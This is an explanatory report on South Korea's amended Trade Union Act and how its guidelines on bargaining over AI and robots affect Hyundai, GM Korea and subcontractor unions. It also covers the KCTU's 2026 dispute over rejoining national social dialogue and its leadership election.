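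Those damages gave the act its nickname. After a 2009 strike at SsangYong Motor, now KG Mobility, a court ordered the strikers' side to pay 4.7 billion won. In 2014 supporters began sending donations in yellow envelopes, like the ones Korean employers used to hand out wages in. The National Assembly passed the amendment in August 2025, and it took effect on 10 March 2026.

### What employers must discuss and what unions may strike over

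Before the amendment, paragraph 5 covered disagreements over working conditions such as pay, hours, welfare and dismissal. The new wording adds disagreements over workers' status, the employer's clear breaches of a collective agreement, and managerial decisions that affect working conditions, according to *개정 '노란봉투법' 시행령 및 고용노동부 해석지침이 확정되었습니다* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Shin & Kim.

This definition matters most for strikes. Before striking, a union has to win a vote of its members and take the dispute to a labour relations commission, a state body that mediates labour disputes. If the disagreement is not legally a labour dispute, the strike can be unlawful even when the union has followed every step.

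The duty to negotiate comes from other articles of the same law. An employer who refuses or delays bargaining without good reason commits an unfair labour practice, which is a criminal offence. The employer has to negotiate in good faith but does not have to agree. If the subject is mandatory, such as pay, the employer must negotiate, and union members can strike if the talks fail. The employer may also negotiate and sign an agreement on a voluntary subject, but is free to refuse.

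The labour ministry holds that the right to strike has the same limits as the right to bargain, so a union cannot lawfully strike mainly over a voluntary subject. Unions still have some room, because Korean courts judge a strike with several aims by its principal one. A branch that strikes mainly over pay does not lose legal protection just because it also demands that the Atlas robot be kept out of the plant. A strike aimed only at stopping the robot would be much riskier.

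### The ministry's guidelines

The ministry published draft guidelines on the amended law in December 2025. Unions complained that the draft weakened employers' liability, while employers found it vague, according to The Korea Times' *New guidelines on 'Yellow Envelope Law' rekindle dispute between labor, business* (2025). Under the final version of February 2026, a decision to invest, merge or sell a business was not subject to collective bargaining, but resulting layoffs and transfers were, including those that workers could already foresee.

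Two disputes in the chip industry then tested this line. Unions demanded a fixed share of operating profit as bonuses, and a union at Samsung Electronics tried to bring the company's planned chip plant in the south-west into collective bargaining. President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet on 21 July that the plant should not become a subject of industrial action, The Korea Herald reported. On 3 September the ministry issued a second, more detailed set of guidelines.

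The September guidelines cover AI by name. Shin & Kim's newsletter of 8 September, which quotes them at length, describes a two-stage test. A company does not have to negotiate while it is still considering a new technology, or once it has announced one, if a change in working conditions is only possible. The duty begins once the company's detailed plans, such as a staffing plan, make it possible to "objectively expect" such a change.

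From then on, the company must negotiate over transfers caused by restructuring, measures to protect jobs, changes in working hours, and safety measures for new ways of working. The decision to adopt the technology remains a voluntary subject of bargaining.

The company only has to be drawing up a staffing plan, not to have finished it, provided that someone has confirmed or announced this. Money Today's *Government* (2026) gives internal notices and labour-management council papers as examples of evidence. *Can't Strike Because of 'N% Performance Bonuses'* (Cho, 2026) gives the condition as an announcement of layoffs or transfers, which is narrower than the guidelines' wording. A union that has seen an internal notice could rely on it even if management has told the workforce nothing.

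The guidelines also treat bonuses tied to a fixed share of profit as a voluntary subject, which would cover the Hyundai branch's demand for 30 per cent of net profit. But the ministry published the guidelines nine days after Hyundai and Kia reached tentative deals on 25 August, so the two carmakers had only the February text to guide them during negotiations.

Neither set of guidelines binds the courts. Vice Minister Kwon Chang-jun said the ministry chose to issue guidelines because amending an enforcement decree would have taken at least three months. A labour relations commission can use the guidelines to advise a union to drop a demand, but Kwon acknowledged that a union could still go through mediation and then strike. A court would have to decide later whether the strike had been lawful.

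### Robots, shifts and transfers

The lawyer 김 writes in his column on AI and bargaining that a demand to keep robots out of a factory is not a mandatory subject of bargaining. The Hyundai branch made such a demand in January when it declared that Atlas was unwelcome under any circumstances. The demand would remain a voluntary subject even after Hyundai announced transfers, because it concerns the decision to use robots, not the effects of that decision.

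The branch could still come close to the same result indirectly. Once transfers are under negotiation, it could ask for retraining on full pay for everyone the robot displaces and extra breaks for everyone who works beside it. Hyundai would have to discuss these terms, and if they cost enough, it might choose to postpone the robot.

김 also gives the case of an AI system that allows a plant to go from three shifts to two. Suppose the plant runs around the clock in three eight-hour shifts of 40 people each, and AI speeds up production enough for the company to close at night. Forty people then need other work, and the remaining 80 no longer earn night allowances. The company must negotiate over the transfers and the new hours, but it can refuse to discuss whether to install the system.

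The duty to negotiate is clearest when a company has announced a plan to transfer workers. Under the guidelines, a company that opens or moves a plant must negotiate over the new posts, changed working patterns and support such as commuting or moving allowances. The same reasoning applies when a robot displaces a worker from one line to another.

Employers object even to this. In a statement reported in Financial News' *KEF* (2026), the Korea Enterprises Federation called such transfers ordinary personnel decisions that usually leave no one worse off, and warned that a new plant could stand idle if a dispute kept experienced staff from moving there. The warning is reasonable for a chip plant that needs hard-to-hire specialists. The claim that transfers usually leave no one worse off is weaker, because a transfer can easily cut the pay of someone who depends on overtime and night work.

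The mere possibility of job cuts does not oblige an employer to negotiate. In July, Hyundai had not decided whether to use humanoid robots at its Korean plants, so on the ministry's reading it could have refused to negotiate over their effects there, although its unions already had good reason to ask about them.

The difficult cases are those in which layoffs are more than a possibility but not yet a plan. Before the February guidelines were final, The Asia Business Daily's *Yellow Envelope Act* raised the question of when layoffs are "objectively expected". A consultant might recommend cutting 200 posts, and the finance department might budget for a lower wage bill next year, before anyone in personnel has written a staffing plan. Management could call this a forecast, while the union could argue that the company was already planning layoffs.

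Robots make this line especially hard to draw. A company usually compares the price of a machine with the wages it will save, as the Hyundai branch did when it compared Atlas with three workers. If management approves the purchase because one robot will do three people's work, it has in effect also made a staffing decision. The union could then argue that the duty to negotiate began with the purchase. But it would need to see the investment proposal, which the company has good reason to keep confidential.

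### Notice before the duty begins

A company may not yet have a staffing plan when it gives the notice that the KMWU wants. In that case, under the ministry's interpretation, the company is not yet obliged to bargain over the union's demand.

| Month | What the company does | Position under the September guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| January | Approves a fleet of robot carts | No duty to negotiate |
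| March | Signs the contract with the supplier | No duty to negotiate |
| May | Starts drawing up a staffing plan | Duty begins if the union can confirm that the plan exists |
| June | Puts the plan before the labour-management council | Duty to negotiate over the effects |
| September | Installs the carts | Duty to negotiate over the effects |

The union would want to be told in January, when management can still choose a slower cart or a smaller fleet, but the duty starts in May at the earliest, after the company has signed the contract. Management could also put off the staffing plan until August and leave only a few weeks for negotiation.

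Kwon said that unions could still ask to negotiate voluntary subjects, which employers have no duty to bargain over, and that an agreement on them would be valid. A company can therefore accept a notice clause in return for concessions such as lower pay demands. If it refuses to discuss the clause, the union probably cannot accuse it of an unfair labour practice, and a strike called mainly to obtain notice might be unlawful.

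| Demand | While changes are only possible | Once a staffing plan is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep robots out | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Notice of AI | Voluntary | Too late to affect the purchase |
| Joint assessment | Voluntary | Effects mandatory, though not necessarily a joint study |
| Employment guarantee tied to new technology | Voluntary | Mandatory as a measure to protect jobs |

The table applies the ministry's test to the union's demands, and a court could draw the lines elsewhere. The demand for disclosure of data and algorithms is harder to classify. If an algorithm's score decides someone's raise, the scoring rules are close to a rule on pay, and the union can argue that the employer must bargain over them whatever technology produces the score. The case is weaker for counting how often GM Korea's office staff use Glean, unless the counts affect appraisals. 오 believes that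 the counts can only be meant for appraisals, and argues in his Pressian column that such an important change to working conditions should have gone through bargaining and consultation.

Unions can already get early information from another source, the labour-management councils that workplaces with at least 30 employees must have. The law on these councils lists new machinery and technology among the subjects for consultation. Employers must also report their staffing plans to the council, which meets every three months. Council papers count as evidence under the guidelines, so a question at a meeting could help the union show that the duty to negotiate has begun. A vague answer from management would not help much, and the council cannot stop the employer from buying the technology.

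The union could also rewrite its demand so that the company must give notice as soon as it starts work on a staffing plan. The clause would then concern matters the company must already negotiate, so the company could hardly refuse to discuss it. But the union would lose its influence over which machine the company buys, which was much of the reason for asking for notice.

If a company accepts a notice clause, the clause's place in the agreement may affect whether the union can strike when the company breaks it. The amended paragraph 5 lets a union treat a clear breach of an agreement as a labour dispute only if the clause covers pay, working time, discipline and dismissal, or safety. A company that broke a general clause on technology would still be in breach of contract, but the union might not be able to strike. The union would be in a stronger position if the clause required notice of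 new robots for safety reasons.

### Management rights and the unions' answer

Jisoon Park, a law professor at Korea University, told Asia Business Daily in March that the new paragraph 5 brings constitutionally protected management rights into conflict with workers' rights. Article 33 of the constitution gives workers the rights to organise, bargain collectively and take collective action. The constitution does not mention management rights, but the Supreme Court has derived them from its articles on property, free choice of occupation and economic freedom.

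Park objected that a company cannot freely run a business if it has to defend every investment against a possible strike. Shareholders bear the loss if an investment fails, and workers who helped block a better one would not have to compensate them. He accepted that layoffs and transfers become subjects of bargaining, but complained about the growing burden on companies.

After the September guidelines, Park added that almost all managerial decisions involve workers' interests. This is the main difficulty with the wording of paragraph 5, since a rule that covers any decision affecting working conditions could cover nearly every decision a company makes. Park wants the National Assembly to authorise an enforcement decree with detailed standards, which would carry more legal weight than guidelines.

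The unions also base their argument on the constitution but reach the opposite conclusion. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions argued that ministry guidelines cannot restrict constitutional rights and demanded that the ministry scrap the guidelines, as 박 (2026) reports in *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만"*. The Sarangbang Group for Human Rights (2026) had already objected in January that the draft guidelines narrowed the range of disputes that the law had just widened. It wanted workers to have a say in company decisions that affect society well beyond the workplace.

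The unions have a good argument from the wording of the law. Paragraph 5 refers to managerial decisions that affect working conditions, but the ministry treats only the effects of those decisions as negotiable. Layoffs and transfers were already largely a matter of working conditions under the old law, so if the amendment covers nothing else, it is hard to see why the National Assembly added the reference to managerial decisions. The ministry can answer that the amendment brings negotiation forward to when a change in conditions becomes foreseeable, rather than when it happens.

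The text gives less support to the wider participation Sarangbang wants. Paragraph 5 still requires an effect on working conditions, so a union could not use it to challenge an investment simply because it was bad for the region or the climate.

Employers think the ministry's line protects them too little. Shin & Kim point out that a new plant or technology almost always leads to transfers eventually, so the guidelines may only postpone the dispute. The firm advises companies not to refuse a request just because the guidelines classify it as voluntary, since a commission or court may disagree and refusing to bargain is an offence. The Korea Enterprises Federation wants the National Assembly to pass a law excluding both the decision and the resulting transfers from mandatory bargaining. That would settle the uncertainty by removing most of what the unions gained, including talks over the lost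 shift in 김's example.

The rulings of 2026 dealt mainly with which companies must negotiate, but four Supreme Court judges touched on managerial decisions in a May dissent on a case under the old law. They noted that a decision to restructure was in principle not open to bargaining, and that the amended paragraph 5 now included managerial decisions. They did not say how broadly the new wording applies.

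### When a company is an employer without hiring

Under the new sentence in paragraph 2, a company that can control and determine workers' conditions "substantially and specifically" is their employer "to that extent", even without an employment contract. Its duty to negotiate therefore covers only those conditions. For example, a shipbuilder that controls the scaffolding and ventilation may have to negotiate over safety with a subcontractor's welders, while the subcontractor remains responsible for their holidays.

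The Supreme Court of Korea's May judgment, *2018다296229 단체교섭청구의 소* (2026), shows how much the amendment changed. The published text omits the parties' names, but the case is the KMWU's suit against Hyundai Heavy Industries. The industrial union had asked the shipbuilder five times in April and May 2016 to negotiate with its subcontractors' workers, and the company refused on the grounds that it was not their employer. The union lost the case ten years after making those requests.

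The majority held that under the old law only a company with an express or implied employment contract had to bargain. It read the word "employer" strictly, partly because refusing to bargain carried a criminal penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about 13,000 US dollars). It also reasoned that the National Assembly had chosen to widen the definition without applying the change to earlier cases, and that courts should interpret the new wording when a case under the new law reaches them.

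The four dissenters would have applied a test of control to the old law as well. They asked whether the shipbuilder could in practice decide, on its own, something with a considerable effect on the condition in dispute, and whether the workers depended on it so heavily that they needed to bargain with it. They then went through the union's eight demands:

- On safety and compensation for accidents, the shipbuilder had to negotiate, because safety law already made it responsible for subcontractors' workers on its site.
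- On keeping jobs when a subcontractor closed, it also had to negotiate, because it alone could make the next subcontractor take over the workers.
- On an employment guarantee, the demand was unclear. The union might have been contesting the restructuring itself or asking for ways to avoid dismissals, and the lower court should have found out which.
- On the labour-management council, it had no duty, because that law covers only a company's own employees.
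- On union activities, bargaining procedure, disputes and the effect of an agreement, it had to negotiate as far as these related to safety or to keeping jobs.

The dissent is not binding, but it is likely to influence cases under the new law because its test of control uses nearly the same words as the new paragraph 2. It also implies that a subcontractors' union asking a carmaker to "guarantee employment" against robots should specify whether it wants the carmaker to stop the robots or find other work for the people they replace.

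The same approach works less well when robots take over the work of a whole subcontractor. The dissenters' reasoning on closures depends on a new subcontractor that can hire the old one's staff. If Hyundai replaced a parts-sequencing contractor with Atlas robots, there would be no new contractor. The workers could ask Hyundai to hire them or place them with another supplier, but a court would first have to accept that Hyundai controls that outcome.

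AI can also make a company an employer. According to 김, a company should check whether it counts as one if its AI system directly decides which tasks subcontractors' workers do, how and when they do them, or what performance scores they get. A subcontractor's foreman may once have told each worker which part to fetch and how quickly. If a carmaker's software now does this, the carmaker controls the pace of work and may have to negotiate over it. To avoid this, a company could leave such decisions to the subcontractor, but it would lose some of the efficiency it bought the software for.

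### The claims of subcontracted workers

On the day the act took effect, 407 subcontractor unions across the economy asked principal employers to negotiate. More than 20,000 KMWU members in 58 branches made demands. Asia Business Daily counted 16 companies involved on 12 March, and IndustriALL counted 18 later that month. By 15 April, Park Sang-man was citing 19 workplaces, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Metal Workers' Union*.

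The simplest explanation is that the union kept adding requests after the first days. Counting workplaces instead of companies could also raise the total, since one company can have several plants. None of the three sources gives a full list, so the most precise count the evidence supports is at least 16 in the first days and 18 or 19 by mid-April.

Few of the companies replied. IndustriALL reported that two had acknowledged the demands, and Park counted three in April. He said that Hyundai Motor Group had not answered. Courts had already recognised Hyundai Steel as a principal employer, but it refused to accept the documents, so the union sent them by fax and post. The May judgment weakens earlier rulings of that kind if they rested on the old law, but a refusal after 10 March falls under the new law.

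The picture was similar outside the metal industries. By 13 April, 536 KCTU branches had approached 430 principal employers, and only 30 of these employers, or 7 per cent, had publicly announced receiving a request. This announcement starts the bargaining procedure. An employer must post the request for a week so that other unions can join, and until it does, the union needs help from a labour relations commission to reach negotiations.

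Hanwha Ocean and POSCO started the procedure and accepted further requests until 17 March. Hanwha Ocean's position was clearer for subcontractors that work only at its shipyard than for caterers that also serve other companies' sites, because no single customer controls all the caterers' work. POSCO was still examining whether it had enough control over its subcontractors' workers and expected to need a ruling from the Central Labor Relations Commission.

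Some of the demands went well beyond safety. Subcontractors' unions at Hanwha Ocean wanted, among other things, a 650 per cent bonus and holiday pay to narrow the gap with the shipbuilder's own staff. The shipbuilder can argue that each subcontractor sets its own wages. The unions can reply that the shipbuilder sets the contract price, which limits what a subcontractor can pay. The dissenters asked whether a subcontractor has any real discretion, which would favour the unions where the price leaves no margin.

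By July, except in parts of the public sector, the labour relations commissions had told the principal in most subcontracting relationships to bargain at least over safety or the working environment, according to a column of 24 July on Shin & Kim's website. The courts will probably make the final decision, according to the same column. The rulings help workers who want to negotiate over robot carts that cross subcontractors' routes, since a collision is a matter of safety, but they do not settle whether a carmaker has to negotiate over the haulers' jobs.

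Kim Jun Young, president of the rival metal federation, was similarly cautious in March. He said that safety and health were only "the starting line" for the federation's 3,500 subcontracted workers at POSCO, and that he expected bargaining to cover more subjects over time.

### One bargaining channel

Korean law requires the unions at a workplace to have a single representative. If they cannot agree on one, a union with more than half of the members takes that role. In February the government amended the enforcement decree to adapt this rule to subcontracting, and the ministry and the Central Labor Relations Commission issued a manual, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Younghoon* (2026).

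Employers want a single set of talks because a large company can have hundreds of subcontractors. *노동조합법 2·3조 개정 주요 질의답변* (2025), the labour ministry's questions and answers on the bill, addresses their claim that they would have to bargain with tens or hundreds of firms every day of the year. A single set of talks also makes it less likely that two unions will win conflicting rules for the same shipyard.

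The KMWU objects to the ministry treating all of a company's subcontracted workers as one bargaining unit. IndustriALL warns that larger in-house unions could push smaller ones aside. If a car plant's subcontractors employed 900 union members to do maintenance and 100 to move parts, the maintenance workers would choose the representative. They might accept robot carts in return for a bonus, although only the 100 who move parts would lose their work to the carts.

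At POSCO, both the KMWU and its rival submitted demands, and a single bargaining channel could leave the rival negotiating for the KMWU's members. A labour relations commission can split a workforce into separate bargaining units when interests or working conditions differ widely. Workers whose tasks a company plans to automate would have a good case for a separate unit, but they would have to make it before the talks begin, perhaps before they know about the robots.

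### GM's automation index for suppliers

General Motors influences work in factories that it neither owns nor runs. In March 2026 it began sending suppliers around the world a survey called OAMI, in which they rate how automated their production is. According to 오, the index covers the stages from buying raw materials to final delivery and has five levels: manual work, basic mechanisation, semi-automation, integrated automation, and a smart factory that adapts its production using AI and data.

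GM Korea has briefed its direct suppliers on the index. Kwon reported that the company was expected to use it to evaluate Korean suppliers, starting with the development of its next vehicle model. A parts maker with a low score might then lose a contract to one with more robots.

오 argues that if GM can set standards for automation throughout its supply chain, the workers there should be able to bargain with GM over jobs, safety and the pace of work. He considers this the purpose of the new paragraph 2. GM could reply that every customer makes demands on price, quality and delivery without becoming an employer. But the index rates how a supplier makes a part as well as the part it delivers, which brings GM closer to controlling the work.

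How much control GM has over a supplier's choice of machines depends on what it does with the score. If it only collects the answers, each supplier remains free to choose. If it requires level four for the next contract, a supplier that sells 80 per cent of its output to GM has little choice but to automate, while one that sells 15 per cent can look for other customers. The dissenters in the shipbuilding case would have considered the customer's share of a subcontractor's business, the subcontractor's chances of finding other work, and the standards for renewing its contract. But they were writing about people who worked on the shipbuilder's own site, and parts makers have their own factories.

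Even a supplier's union that proved GM's control would face a second problem. GM decides how much automation it wants, but on the ministry's reading that is a decision about technology, which employers may negotiate but don't have to. Employers must negotiate transfers and working hours, but the supplier decides those. GM could therefore refuse to discuss both the index and its effects, leaving the workers to bargain with a supplier that brought in robots because GM demanded them.

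A court could close this gap by ruling that a company that imposes a binding score on a supplier also controls the score's foreseeable effects. If everyone knows that moving from level two to level four will remove a third of the jobs on a line, GM has in practice decided on the job cuts as well as the machines. The argument is much weaker if the supplier can raise its score in other ways, such as automating its warehouse instead of its assembly work.

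The GM Korea branch instead asked for a supply chain committee that would include suppliers' workers as well as managers. The branch represents GM Korea's own employees, so the company probably has no duty to negotiate with it over jobs at other firms. A committee that GM Korea joined voluntarily would avoid the question of who employs whom. It could ask how much the score counts towards a contract and give suppliers time to retrain staff before a higher level became compulsory. But the index is a global GM measure, and managers in Korea may have no power to change it.

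## The KCTU's AI response team and the national talks

Many workers at GM's Korean suppliers probably have no union that could raise the index with the company, since only about 13 per cent of eligible Korean workers belong to one. The rest depend on legislation and government programmes for protection from AI at work. Company branches have little influence over either, and it is mainly confederations such as the KCTU that deal with the government.

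### What branches cannot negotiate

Company bargaining can leave some workers without retraining. Suppose a parts maker with 60 employees and no union buys robots and dismisses 20 people. An employment guarantee at Hyundai would not cover them, and their own employer would have little reason to pay for training that benefits another company. A public scheme could pay for the training and support them while they retrain.

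In *AI era forces Korea’s labor, capital to negotiate new ‘survival pact’*, Jung (2026) interviewed scholars who wanted new rules for such cases. Ahn Jong-ki of Korea University called for rules on how companies introduce AI, how workers retrain and how the two sides share the gains. Without them, he expected conflicts that current law could not resolve. He also placed some of the burden on employees, who he thought would lose influence if they insisted on keeping every existing job as it is. Legal scholars told Jung that companies were already trying out AI in job interviews and appraisals, while safeguards on transparency, surveillance and how to challenge a decision remained vague.

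The rules on consent are unsettled too. According to OECD's *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks*, a union's agreement to data collection in a Korean workplace counts as the workers' consent, and where there is no union, the agreement of more than half of the workers counts for all of them. But the Personal Information Protection Act gives each person rights over their data, and only the National Assembly or the courts can settle how the two rules apply together.

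Workers without a union also have few other ways to be heard. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the labour market in Korea* found that consultation with workers appeared less common in Korea than in other member countries. Employers must consult staff before making the rules of employment less favorable to workers, but they may be able to introduce an AI system without changing those rules.

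It is unclear when the KCTU formed its AI response team, who sits on it, what it does and whether it has published anything. Jung's February report on the confederation's talks with the government over AI does not mention the team. The KCTU's public statements on AI in early 2026 came from its elected officers, including its chair, Yang Kyung-soo.

### The government's plan and the "great cart"

The KCTU began the year by joining criticism of the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. The National AI Strategy Committee, the government body responsible for the plan, had published a draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 4 January. Civil-society organisations submitted a 41-page opinion on the last day and called a press briefing for 8 January. The KCTU was one of the 17 hosts, alongside lawyers', consumer and women's groups. Hong Ji-wook, a KCTU vice-chair, was due to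 speak about labour.

In a press notice of 7 January, the organisations complained that the draft promoted the development and use of AI but did little to control its risks or make companies responsible for them. They also said it gave no rights or remedies to people affected by AI, disregarded the principles of data protection and lacked democratic oversight. On data, they objected that the drafters treated as settled a change in the law that would let companies use personal information and government records in their original form.

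The lack of remedies is the complaint closest to the metal workers' demands, because the AI Basic Act may not cover a carmaker that only subscribes to personnel software. The organisations wanted the plan to give workers, students, patients and others their own rights and a procedure for seeking redress. A worker could then challenge a ranking without depending on a company branch.

The labour ministry had more modest plans for 2026. It intended to survey AI's effects by industry and occupation and to write a guideline on AI ethics at work, according to ITIF, which approved of this approach in its critique of the KCTU. A guideline can encourage careful employers, but it would not by itself give workers a right they could enforce in court.

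President Lee Jae Myung took a harder line in late January. He told a meeting of officials that a union seemed to have declared it would keep robots out of production sites. He accepted that this might be a tactic but said people had to adapt quickly. The activist Hong Myung-kyo (2026) quotes these remarks in *민주노총, '사회적 대화 참여'가 아니라 '전략 없음'이 문제다!*, a column on the confederation and AI. The Korea Times quoted the president's best-known line: "you cannot dodge a great cart that is rolling toward you."

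Park Sang-man answered in April. He told the newspaper, "Our goal is not to stop the future," but said workers should still have a place in it. He also said no company should deploy AI "without workers at the table".

The president and Park disagreed more about who would decide how robots were introduced than about whether they would come. The president's image of a cart leaves out the people who load and steer it, and Park wanted workers to be among them. The president's argument was stronger against the Hyundai branch's January statement on Atlas, although even that statement left room for robots that the union had agreed to.

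On 29 June, the government announced three national "mega projects": semiconductors, physical AI such as robots, and AI data centres. 장 (2026) asked in a column, *'3대 메가 프로젝트'라는 피지컬AI, 한국 노동운동은 왜 침묵하는가*, why the labour movement was silent. The metal workers had in fact demanded job guarantees against robots at their rally 19 days earlier, but they directed that demand at carmakers, and it did not address how the government should run a national programme for physical AI.

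### A direct channel to the ministry

The KCTU and the labour ministry launched their consultative body on 11 February. Their representatives were to meet every month to discuss labour issues and seek agreement. Vice Labour Minister Kwon Chang-jun called it the first structured channel for regular policy talks between the government and the KCTU. He said the ministry would use it to hear from workers and reflect their views in policy on AI and industrial change.

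Lee Yang-soo, a vice president of the KCTU, asked the government at the launch to accept responsibilities that went beyond individual companies. The confederation said in a statement that people had to come before profit and that the government's choices would largely decide whether the transition brought insecurity or a better life. Jung reported no specific proposals on notice, data or retraining, and did not list the body's members.

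Official figures published that day showed that employment in professional, scientific and technical services was 98,000 lower in January than a year earlier, the largest fall since the current industry classification began in 2013. An official said AI could be one factor slowing recruitment in the sector.

The ministry had opened a similar body with the Federation of Korean Trade Unions two days earlier. It planned another with the Korea Enterprises Federation for 24 February. Separate talks are easier to arrange because opponents do not have to meet. But the ministry cannot make promises on behalf of employers, and the KCTU cannot question employers directly about their plans for robots. It is unclear whether the monthly meetings have led to any agreement on AI.

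### The council and its AI committee

Unions do meet employers in the Economic, Social and Labor Council, a presidential advisory body on labour policy that also includes the government. The KCTU has been absent from the council and its predecessor for 27 years. Much of its distrust dates from the Asian financial crisis, when its leaders signed a 1998 agreement with employers and the government that made layoffs easier. Delegates rejected the deal, the leaders resigned, and the KCTU left the following year.

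The council held its first plenary session under President Lee on 19 March 2026 and announced seven committees, including one on "labor-management coexistence in the AI transition", The Korea Times reported. At a briefing the day before, the council's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, promised to create conditions in which the KCTU could take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jihyung*.

The AI committee first met in May. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea launches tripartite committee on AI and labour*, it was to spend a year on changes to jobs, the use of workers' data and the adoption of AI in industry. These subjects overlap closely with the metal workers' demands. The committee has 17 members: a chair, three representatives each from labour and management, four from the government and six representing the public interest, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches tripartite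 committee to tackle AI's impact on labor*. The chair, Hwang Deok-soon, was a presidential secretary for jobs under an earlier government.

While the KCTU stays out of the council, it has no official voice in these talks, and it may be running out of time to gain one. Its next leaders take office in January 2027, so even if they rejoined at once, the committee would have about four months of its year left.

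### The assembly that lost its quorum

Yang wanted to return in the autumn. Most of the KCTU's central executive committee voted against the idea, according to Hong, so Yang used his authority as chair to put it to the delegates. His motion set three conditions: the council had to work by consensus, guarantee industrial unions a role and change its name.

The delegates met in Goyang, near Seoul, on 7 October. After about three hours of debate, Yang counted 790 delegates in the hall out of a total of 1,766, as Yonhap (2026) reported in *민주노총, 사회적 대화 복귀 표결 무산…대의원 과반 미달*. He needed 884 for a vote. There had been 1,061 at the start, but around 250 walked out, complaining of too little debate. *위원장 선거 앞둔 민주노총, 사회적 대화 표결 무산 '책임 공방'* (최, 2026) puts the total at 1,917, which would have raised the quorum to 959.

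최 adds that observers expected the motion to pass and saw the walkout as a way to prevent a vote. If all 1,061 delegates had stayed and a simple majority was enough, the motion would have needed 531 votes. Even if everyone who left had voted against it, Yang could have won with the votes of about two-thirds of the 790 who remained.

Yang considered an online assembly. On 9 October he dropped that plan and said he would let the members express their view through the leadership election, 세계일보 reported. He apologised for the assembly's failure but accused the delegates who left of creating the situation the government and employers would most welcome.

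Nineteen of the roughly 50 members of the executive committee blamed Yang instead. In a joint statement, they said he had forced the issue without answering the objections and had accused opponents of helping the other side. They wanted the confederation first to agree on its goals and main demands and win public attention for them, so that the government would have to respond. Eom Gil-yong, head of the public-service and transport workers' union, signed the statement and soon stood against Yang for the leadership.

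### The leadership election

Four slates stood in the election. *민주노총 위원장 선거 4파전…사회적 교섭·‘양경수 6년’ 평가 쟁점* (이, 2026) sets out their positions at the start of the campaign. *민주노총 위원장 결선, 엄길용 vs 양경수…최대 쟁점은 '사회적 대화'* (최, 2026) reports the results that the KCTU announced on 26 November.

| Candidate for chair | First-round votes | Share of votes cast | Position on national talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Kyung-soo | 227,901 | 36.18% | Call the delegates at once to decide on negotiations |
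| Eom Gil-yong | 199,449 | 31.67% | Build strength and alternatives first; talk directly to the government |
| Kim Min-young | 90,573 | 14.38% | Refuse a council whose agenda would weaken labour rights |
| Choi Jun-sik | 79,759 | 12.66% | Accepts the need for talks, after preparation and with members' consent |

About 65 per cent of the 975,279 eligible members voted. Nobody won a majority, so Yang and Eom went through to a runoff. 조 (2026) reported in *민주노총, '특정 후보 뽑으면 커피쿠폰 제공' 약속한 2개 지부 표 무효처리* that the electoral commission later annulled the votes of two insurance branches that had promised coffee coupons while campaigning for one slate. This probably explains why the totals newspapers printed in December were slightly lower for both finalists.

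Voting in the runoff began on 6 December and was to end on 10 December, as 소 (2026) reported in *민주노총, 10일까지 차기 위원장 결선 투표*. Both eliminated candidates backed Eom, according to Kim (2026) in *KCTU runoff begins Sunday as candidates clash over social dialogue*. If the same people voted again and the finalists kept their supporters, Yang would need about 71,000 of the eliminated candidates' 170,332 votes, or 42 per cent, to win. Choi's voters could decide the result, because they numbered almost 80,000 and Choi, unlike Eom, accepted the need for talks.

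The vote is an imperfect way to settle the question of the council. Yang was seeking a third consecutive term, which no chair had won before, and Eom promised to change the rules to forbid one. Members who agreed with Yang about the council could therefore still vote against him because they wanted a new leader. A victory for Yang would not settle the question either, since he promised another delegate vote, this time online.

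### Joining the council or staying out

Yang's main argument was that unions could strike and negotiate at the same time. "Struggle and negotiation are not an either-or choice," he said, according to Kim. AI strengthens his case in one respect, because the council's committee is already discussing workers' data, and its recommendations could influence legislation whether or not the KCTU helped write them.

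Another reason to join is that employers take part. Companies decide which robots to buy and know what they expect the machines to do, so a rule on early notice is more likely to work if they help write it. The KMWU also has a particular interest in Yang's condition on industrial unions, because Hyundai and Kia stay out of its central talks. A seat for industrial unions would give the KMWU a place to press for the multi-employer bargaining that its delegates wanted in March, although the council could only advise.

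Eom argued that the KCTU had repeatedly made concessions in forums that included employers' groups, and he wanted it to negotiate only with the government. His most recent example was the KCTU's part in talks on "mega-special zones", areas for which the government wanted special economic rules. During the talks, the ruling party introduced a bill that would exempt the zones from some labour protections. Eom said the confederation had stayed in the talks and missed its chance to fight back.

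The bill is good evidence that taking part in talks does not stop the ruling party from legislating. It is weaker evidence for Eom's alternative, because the party could also legislate during direct talks with the ministry. The KCTU has had a direct channel since February. Kim's report and those by 최 on the autumn dispute mention no agreement on AI from that channel, although Eom would have had good reason to cite one. An agreement may still exist, but direct talks have no obvious record of success that would favor them over the council.

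Yang's condition that the council work by consensus would let the KCTU block some of the concessions that Eom feared, such as looser rules on layoffs. Employers could also block a duty to assess AI with the union. On AI, consensus would favour employers, because the unions want new rules and companies can mostly carry on under the existing ones.

Neither finalist made AI central to his programme. According to Kim, Yang proposed four subjects for negotiation: a four-day week, a later retirement age, permanent jobs for irregular workers and labour-law protection for workplaces with fewer than five employees. If robots reduced the amount of work, a shorter week would spread what remained among more people, but it would not help with notice, data or monitoring. Eom wanted the government to scrap its decree and guidelines on the Yellow Envelope Act. Scrapping the guidelines would directly affect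 the metal workers, because they let employers refuse to bargain over the decision to adopt AI.

### Hong Myung-kyo's criticism

Hong, an activist with the group Platform C, considered the argument over the council a false issue. He thought the KCTU's real problem was that it had no strategy, especially on AI, and would therefore have little to say in any talks. Eom also accused the KCTU of having no strategy for industrial change.

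Hong's main evidence is a television debate on robots and jobs that MBC broadcast on 24 February. Han Jae-kwon, a professor of robotics, said that skilled workers were badly needed to teach robots and called for a system to retrain and re-employ them for that work. Yang agreed, saying that carmakers' workers had valuable skills and that AI models had learned from material the public had produced. He argued that society should recognise the right of workers and citizens to share the wealth, even if they did not own the robots, and that the government could use that money to create good jobs.

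Hong objected that Yang had accepted the arrival of robots and was asking only for compensation, treating workers' right to refuse as something to trade for it. He argued that a worker's practised movements are inseparable from the person, and that workers who sell recordings of them are supplying the data for their own replacement. He thought Yang should have demanded a right to limit or refuse data collection at work, and a rule requiring companies to get workers' consent before introducing algorithms.

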